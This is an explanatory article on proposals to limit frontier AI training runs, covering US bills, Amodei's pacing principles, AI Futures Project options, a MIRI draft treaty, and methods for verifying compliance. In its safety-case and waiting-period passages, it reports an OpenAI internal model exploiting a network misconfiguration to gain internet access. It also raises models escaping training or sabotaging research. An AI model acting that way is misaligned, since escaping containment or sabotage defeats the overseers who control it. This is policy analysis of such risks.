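- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
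- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to advance later frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute, but gives no values for the thresholds.

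The second and fifth principles would let an authority stop a training run without proof that the model was superintelligent. Unlike Sanders and Casar, Amodei would allow training to continue by default. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

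Critics doubt that the first three principles would constrain an unwilling company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the principles but expects that companies could write risk reports that satisfied the law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He also reports that companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. The power to block a training run would help only if the regulator learned enough from those reports and evaluators to use it.

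### How much a waiting period would slow development

Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from speeding up without limit.

If each new model must wait w days before it can help build the next, a chain of such models can add at most 365/w models a year, even if training takes no time. A 90-day wait allows about four a year, and a 60-day wait about six. At the pace of late 2026, when training and testing a frontier model took months, such a wait would have a moderate effect. If automation cut the work on each model to two weeks, a 90-day wait would be by far the longest part of the cycle.

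Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, still called the waiting periods "too fast". He argued that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. He is partly right, because four large steps a year would be faster than most of AI's history. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining that much time would take four to eight waits, even if each delayed progress by its full 90 days.

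Casar responded to Amodei's essay that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei in effect replies that the extra time would be used to make such AI controllable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this was impossible. Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely or how he would notice if he were wrong. The dispute depends on whether AI can be built safely. A slower pace could be enough if safety research can solve the problem in a few years, but if nobody knows how to solve it, a delay of any fixed length only postpones the danger.

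Ben Lorica, a data scientist who is wary of new AI regulation, isn't sure what a ban on self-improvement would prohibit without a clear and enforceable definition. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline counts as self-improvement, and whether it counts if the agent runs experiments and selects the best results.

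A waiting period partly avoids this, because nobody has to decide when assistance becomes self-improvement. The regulator instead has to establish when a model finished training and whether anyone has used it for research on later models. Lorica thinks short delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise. But two of the difficulties he raises remain. The wait applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a company could try to improve its models in small steps, none of which triggers the rule. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

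The exemption for safety work is harder to define. If engineers ask the new model to find errors in the software that monitors reinforcement learning, the fixes make training safer but may also make it more efficient, and the successor benefits either way. An auditor would have to look at what the model did and decide how much of it was safety work.

### Anthropic's own delay and its interests

Anthropic has tried some of these measures on itself. It moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it could last longer. When a new model is more capable than earlier ones, staff must also wait 14 days before using it to help develop later models, except in safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By the formula above, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 steps a year, so Anthropic's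 rule is much weaker than the one Amodei wants for the industry.

During the delay, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. It also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

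A company can keep selling its existing models while pre-training is delayed. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, before it paused the general release of further ones. Its shares began trading the same month. Amodei therefore has an interest in rules that reassure the public while letting the company continue, and in rules that also bind his competitors, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't.

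Whatever the merits of Amodei's proposals, Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than his essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, agreed with many of the proposals. But he said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would displace some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In his essay, Amodei calls for nearly the opposite, a federal law that sets minimum standards and leaves states free to go further. He has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose it in practice.

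Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that rules written with the frontier companies' help would keep newcomers out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this. But a newcomer would still face the full rules once it reached the frontier, when it might have few lawyers and a large training bill. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about the officials who would control it. The power of such officials is a problem for any proposal that lets someone outside the company stop a training run, including the ban.

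Voluntary restraint also has a poor record. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and claims that none of the three took meaningful steps to keep them. This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise. Amodei himself describes Anthropic's current measures as experiments and argues that self-regulation isn't enough.

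### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, before Sanders's bill and Amodei's principles, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a set of rules that the United States could apply on its own. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent "the better part of a week" on the ideas in *How to pace the US frontier* and call them tentative. They propose starting with the simplest option and moving to better but more difficult ones, using either the second or the third but not both.

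The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep in-house. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Inspectors would then only have to check how companies used their chips, without judging any model's abilities.

The second option divides the compute by use. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. With 20,000 chips, the company behind the example model would have 1,000 left for training, so its ten-week run would take nearly four years. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would publish all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. If it used that compute to make its models more capable, its competitors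 would benefit too. This addresses Lorica's problem better than Amodei's exemption does, though published research could also help companies in countries without such a rule.

Under the third option, companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period and would allow about four steps in three years. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Lorica is less convinced by long waits, at least those that require months of public use, because public use may not show what happens when a model gets access to a company's research tools.

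Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the ideal, though it needs the most preparation. The government would set a maximum risk, and independent assessors would decide whether each company stayed below it. They would rely on safety cases, which are structured written arguments, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The assessors would look for the weakest step in each argument. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach outside systems during training. The company would have to show that the chips have no live internet connection, that each of several separate barriers would contain an escape, and that strong attackers have tried and failed to get through.

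OpenAI has described precautions like these, including layers of isolation that it tests with its own strongest models. Lorica notes that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. A safety case written the month before could have described every barrier correctly but missed the misconfiguration.

The acceptable level of risk is also hard to set. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must cause less than a 1% existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or future) per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. If five companies did so independently, the total would be about 45%. Most people would find this unacceptable, so a real limit would have to be far lower. But assessors have no record of past catastrophes to help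 them tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Lifland and colleagues warn that because such assessments are subjective, this option is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

The proposals therefore ask very different things of a regulator.

| Proposal | What the regulator has to judge | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Act, pause | Whether compute reaches 10^25 operations | Stops it |
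| Ban Act, permanent ban | Whether a system is superintelligent or has precursor characteristics | Prohibits it |
| S. 2938 | How a finished system performs in federal tests | None until deployment |
| Amodei, waiting period | Whether a new model is much more capable, and whether its work is safety work | Limits which models can help |
| Amodei, pacing | Whether safety has kept up with capability | Can block it |
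| AI Futures, compute shares | How the company uses its chips | Slows it |
| AI Futures, risk limit | Whether a safety case is convincing | Can block it |

### Predicting capabilities before a run

A regulator who wants to block a run because of what the model will be able to do needs a forecast. The best-established forecasts concern a model's average error in predicting text. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to much smaller models:

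L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as compute grows. OpenAI estimated the constants from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. For the example model, a run with a ten-thousandth of the compute would cost about $6,800, compared with $68 million for the full run. A regulator could reasonably require small runs like these before a large one.

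Lawmakers want to know whether the model can break into a hospital's network or design a pathogen. OpenAI used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but it reported that other abilities were harder to predict. One of these had got worse as models grew, then improved in GPT-4.

Small errors in a forecast can matter a great deal. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, all of which have to succeed, and the model completes each one with probability p, so its chance of completing the attack is p^50. A developer that forecasts p = 0.98 expects the attack to succeed 36% of the time. If p is actually 0.99, the attack succeeds 61% of the time, and at 0.95 only 8%. Real attacks are less regular, and a model can often retry a failed step, but forecasts of them are similarly sensitive to small errors.

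Forecasting has become harder since 2023 because a curve based on pre-training doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. When pre-training begins, the company may not yet have chosen its post-training methods.

Developers also have trouble predicting what existing models will do. According to Sen. Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. On the day Amodei published his principles, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulating models case by case would fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model could be. They feared that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

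The argument is strong against a single decision made before training. An authority could do better by approving the run in stages. It might let the example model train to 10^25 FLOP, test it, and only then allow the next 10^25. Staged approval would catch gradual changes and leave less to forecast at each stage, but it would miss abilities that the tests failed to bring out or that appeared in post-training.

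Security is easier to judge before a run starts because it depends on facts about the company's facilities, such as whether the weights are encrypted, whether the chips can reach the internet, and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. Lorica finds such requirements the least controversial of the proposals he reviewed, and they are a large part of Amodei's first principle. The evidence so far better supports making a run conditional on these precautions than approving or refusing it based on a forecast of the model's abilities. But nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough for a superintelligent model.

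### The White House's position and the bills' prospects

President Donald Trump opposes binding limits of any kind. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and called AI a race with China. He also announced that official documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which may make a legal ban on superintelligence harder to explain. Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models. In June Trump set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

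On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. According to Amodei, it also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might learn that a run was dangerous, but the Accord would not give anyone outside the company the power to stop it. Six days earlier, Casar had objected to voluntary commitments because no other industry works this way.

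The White House mainly argues that American limits would give China the lead. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months or less, so two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Amodei would combine limits at home with tighter controls on chip exports. Neither reply shows how much China would slow down. Sanders proposes negotiating, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons, and his bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Such agreements would require each side to be able to check the other's training runs.

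When the Ban Act appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that the bill had little chance of passing in that Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

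Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the elections. They lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as does S. 2938 unless Congress passes it first, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even if the new majority takes them up, Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Amodei's principles and the AI Futures options had not become bills by the beginning of December.

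## A treaty limiting training runs, and how compliance could be verified

Even if Congress passed the strictest of these proposals, the law would bind only companies within reach of American law. EU law has a similar limit, because Chapter V of the AI Act requires nothing of a company that trains on another continent and sells nothing in the EU. A superintelligent system trained by such a company could still harm people in Europe.

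In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that other countries would join. They want a broad treaty because they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if only the United States paused AI development, and the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to lead to human extinction. Their paper includes a full draft treaty with commentary, but they admit that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

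### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system could do that, which is also a problem for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure the training run, not judge what the finished system could do.

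| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report and written approval before the run, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban starts at a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, and the example model is 60 times over it. Between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models more capable with the same compute. People could keep using existing models, since many are available for anyone to download, but the post-training limit would prevent large modifications to them. Earlier treaties have also set limits below current levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required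 the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships.

Under the draft treaty, a company that wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP must first report its training code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. These duties depend on the amount of compute planned. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. Because either can refuse, the draft gives a rival state a veto over each such run, which none of the laws and bills discussed so far does. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

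The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Companies could still own the chips. The technical body could allow exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as training models for medicine or self-driving cars.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body and appoint its director-general. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The veto is a weakness because members could use it to protect their own training runs. Under the approval rule, China could refuse an American run before it started, but the United States could veto a later order from the technical body to pause it.

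### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on compute become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency improves 3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Enforcing a treaty that limited only compute would then require monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

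Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The treaty's main check would not work against a method that didn't rely on large numbers of AI chips. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

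States would check compliance with the research ban through intelligence work, whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Article IX of an earlier version of the draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Inspectors at monitored training runs could also look for unapproved methods in the code, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

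These checks depend on people doing the research. If models such as OpenAI's automated research intern take over more of the work, inspectors will also have to monitor what people use those models for. Scher and colleagues argued for stopping early partly because, once a model can automate much of AI research, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive measures.

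### Counting and locating chips

Verification starts with the chips, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised ones. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find its clusters above the 16-chip limit, bring them into declared facilities, and give the technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed their destruction.

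New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. China is building its own supply chain, which would need monitors too. Taiwan's diplomatic status complicates monitoring there. But Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, and international nuclear inspectors already work there under an arrangement with the United States.

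Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services can find data centres with around 10,000 or more H100s from signs such as their size and power use. They are unsure whether 1,000 chips could be found, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. National authorities could help by using sales records and requiring owners to report their chips, but a government that wanted to hide a project might mislead the inspectors about its search.

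Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the world's supply. They are responding to the claim that old chips can be ignored because they will soon be a small share of the total. Their argument holds as long as old chips can still train a dangerous model, and algorithmic progress would keep them able to do so for longer.

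### How quickly an inspector has to act

Assume that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, somewhat less than the European Commission assumes. Sixteen of them would reach the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP after

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume calculations at lower precision, which the chip does faster. In both cases, someone with 16 undeclared chips would need years to reach the ban, and better chips or a whistleblower might well end the project first. The monitored level of 10^22 FLOP is much easier to reach, in about 18 days at the slower speed.

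Now take a data centre with 200,000 H100s. It would reach 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold, after

10^25 / (200,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 125,000 seconds,

or about 35 hours. It would pass the treaty's ban in three and a half. In the 90 days between two updates of the register, it could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train the example model ten times.

The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights, but a data centre of this size could do 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, more than three times the limit. Inspectors on periodic visits can confirm that the chips are still there, but only continuous monitoring can catch a prohibited run before it finishes. The draft therefore provides for continuous checks at declared sites, which could include resident inspectors or tamper-proof cameras.

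Arms control offers some precedents for verifying compliance. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could continuously monitor traffic leaving certain former missile factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. A camera can show that nobody has removed a chip, but a prohibited training run may look the same from the outside as a permitted use of the same chips.

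The 16-chip limit also depends on small groups of chips working separately. A hundred such groups working together could do in about 18 days what one group does in five years. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on a task. Detecting cooperation between undeclared sites would still depend heavily on intelligence and informants.

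### Establishing what the chips are doing

Data centres mostly do legitimate work, such as running existing models to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need to distinguish training from this use, called inference.

In large training runs the chips exchange a lot of data, whereas a model can answer questions with much slower connections between them. The technical body could therefore limit the speed of those connections, so that a cluster could serve customers but not train a large model. It could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or have the operator declare its workloads and then rerun some of them to check. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

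Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model's attempts at tasks are themselves inference. If verifiers can't reliably tell the two apart, a rule strict enough to prevent all such training might also stop some services that are useful to ordinary users.

Better technology could reduce this burden. Chip-based mechanisms would record or restrict what a chip does, and some could let an authority disable it remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions able to resist a capable state, if that state would face serious consequences for getting caught. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. Installing the mechanisms would take additional time, though Scher and colleagues hope engineers could adapt existing chips within one or two years if the authorities already knew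 where the chips were.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, concludes more optimistically that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. In one scheme, engineers would install dedicated verification hardware in each data centre, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on the AI chips' own reports. Countries would also set up a data centre that they had all checked, where they could analyse sensitive information without revealing it to each other.

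Another possible layer is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms, it could confirm that the model under evaluation is the one the company trained or deployed, not a weaker substitute. But the summary warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that evaluators still can't keep up with what models can do.

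### Checking a declared run against the record

Inspectors who know that a cluster is training a model still need to check whether it is the model the company declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this without showing them the model or its training data.

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a part.
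2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate points.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the company has to provide a matching transcript. Both sides work with hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents.
4. The company and the inspectors together retrain parts of the model from the transcript, under secure conditions. If the transcript is honest, this should lead to the saved weights.

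If a company had secretly trained a second model, some of its chips would contain snapshots that no declared run could have produced. With an accurate transcript of a run, inspectors could also check whether it followed the rules, including how much compute it used, what share of it was reinforcement learning, and whether the data contained code for cyberattacks. A treaty could therefore set conditions on training without banning every large run.

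Checking a sample of chips may be enough. If each chip saves one snapshot a week at a random time, about a fifth of the chips involved in a 35-hour run would have recorded it, because the run lasts about a fifth of a week. If every chip in the data centre took part, an inspector who checked 20 at random would miss the run only about 1% of the time (0.79^20 ≈ 0.01). If only a tenth of the chips took part, the inspector would need to check about 220 for the same result. The sample size depends on the share of chips involved, so a data centre with ten times as many chips wouldn't need a larger sample if the same share took part.

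But the inspectors in this example arrive after the run has finished. Shavit's system is meant to show whether a company broke the rules in the past few months. This could deter a company that fears getting caught, and Shavit assumes that opponents will cheat only if they can still appear compliant. It would not stop a state willing to break the treaty openly. Someone might also have copied the weights undetectably before the inspectors arrived. For a superintelligent model, Shavit's method would have to be combined with approval before the run and monitoring during it.

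The MIRI draft has both, but it would put trade secrets at greater risk. Staff from the technical body could examine all the code and data for a monitored run, though they couldn't remove storage devices, and the body would log their access. It would also share information about declared runs with both governments. Companies that have limited outside evaluators' access to protect their intellectual property would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese or American inspector. Shavit's approach would reveal much less, but it depends on solving technical problems that he left open, including how to make a false transcript hard to produce.

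The methods for finding chips and inspecting buildings are therefore much more mature than those for examining what happens inside the chips.

| Task | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Count and locate chips | Sales records, satellite images, export controls | An international register and tracking of every new AI chip |
| Inspect data centres | Inspectors, cameras and seals at nuclear sites | Continuous foreign inspection of data centres |
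| Establish what chips compute | Cloud companies' basic records of customers' workloads | Verification hardware and on-chip controls that can resist a state |
| Match a run to its record | Research on proving how a model was trained | Shavit's full system, and a data centre that rival states all trust |

### What critics and proponents say about the costs

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean losing some benefits of AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks even if the chance of human extinction is "only" 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that a less drastic policy would reduce it nearly as much, could reasonably disagree.

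The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide which large training runs could go ahead anywhere in the coalition, and members would generally not sell AI chips to countries outside it. Governments would track researchers and could punish work that is legal today. In urgent cases the director-general could redefine banned research for up to 30 days without waiting for the council to approve the change.

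Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. The first argument is strong if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it. But it does little to show that governments would not misuse their new powers in the meantime, which could last decades. The paper suggests safeguards such as narrow authority and transparency but leaves most of the detail to negotiators.

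Another problem is that a country could withdraw from the treaty. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a country with 200,000 H100s could then train a model with 10^25 FLOP in 35 hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might leave others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more, but would also end many uses of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, sanctions and, if necessary, action by other states to disrupt the project. Such action could lead to a conflict between nuclear powers.

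Countries might have less reason to cheat than in nuclear arms control. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, argues that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. This would deter only governments that believe it. A government confident that it could control the system would still expect enormous benefits from building it, and the speaker concedes that the perceived benefits of AI could be very high.

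A less restrictive treaty would allow large training runs under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes auditing the models, security and management of any developer that exceeds a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This approach would preserve more of AI's benefits, but the institutes would have to judge how dangerous an unfinished model was. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would mostly count computing operations. Countries would still need to verify that nobody was training outside the system.

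Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, considers any treaty a "non-starter" in the United States because the Senate would have to ratify it. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that he expects the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate directly after an AI incident with a large death toll. But he said the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence did not exist. An emergency agreement would need that technology as much as a treaty would, and there would be less time to develop it.

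Research on verification is useful even to people who oppose the treaty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power. They still recommend faster work on verification, so that governments that distrust each other have the option of an agreement.

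### What governments agreed to in 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission, but not the leaders of the United States, China or Britain.

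The call is for UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. But the call isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. Its proposed mandatory tests would come before deployment, as in S. 2938, not before training or in-house use. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

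On 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies made a further pledge in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (summarised in Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

The United States and China, whose participation matters most, have agreed to less than a treaty limiting training runs. After the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has any means of verification or enforcement, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced the risk of misunderstandings without limiting weapons. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said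 the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The incident channel could still help if a model escaped during training, because one government could warn the other before the other mistook the model's intrusion for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other.

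The US and Chinese governments would need far more staff and information to check each other's training runs. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and no specialised central body has a mandate for AI safety.

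The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. They could start by testing some of these methods in their own data centres, before the United States and China agree on any limit to training.
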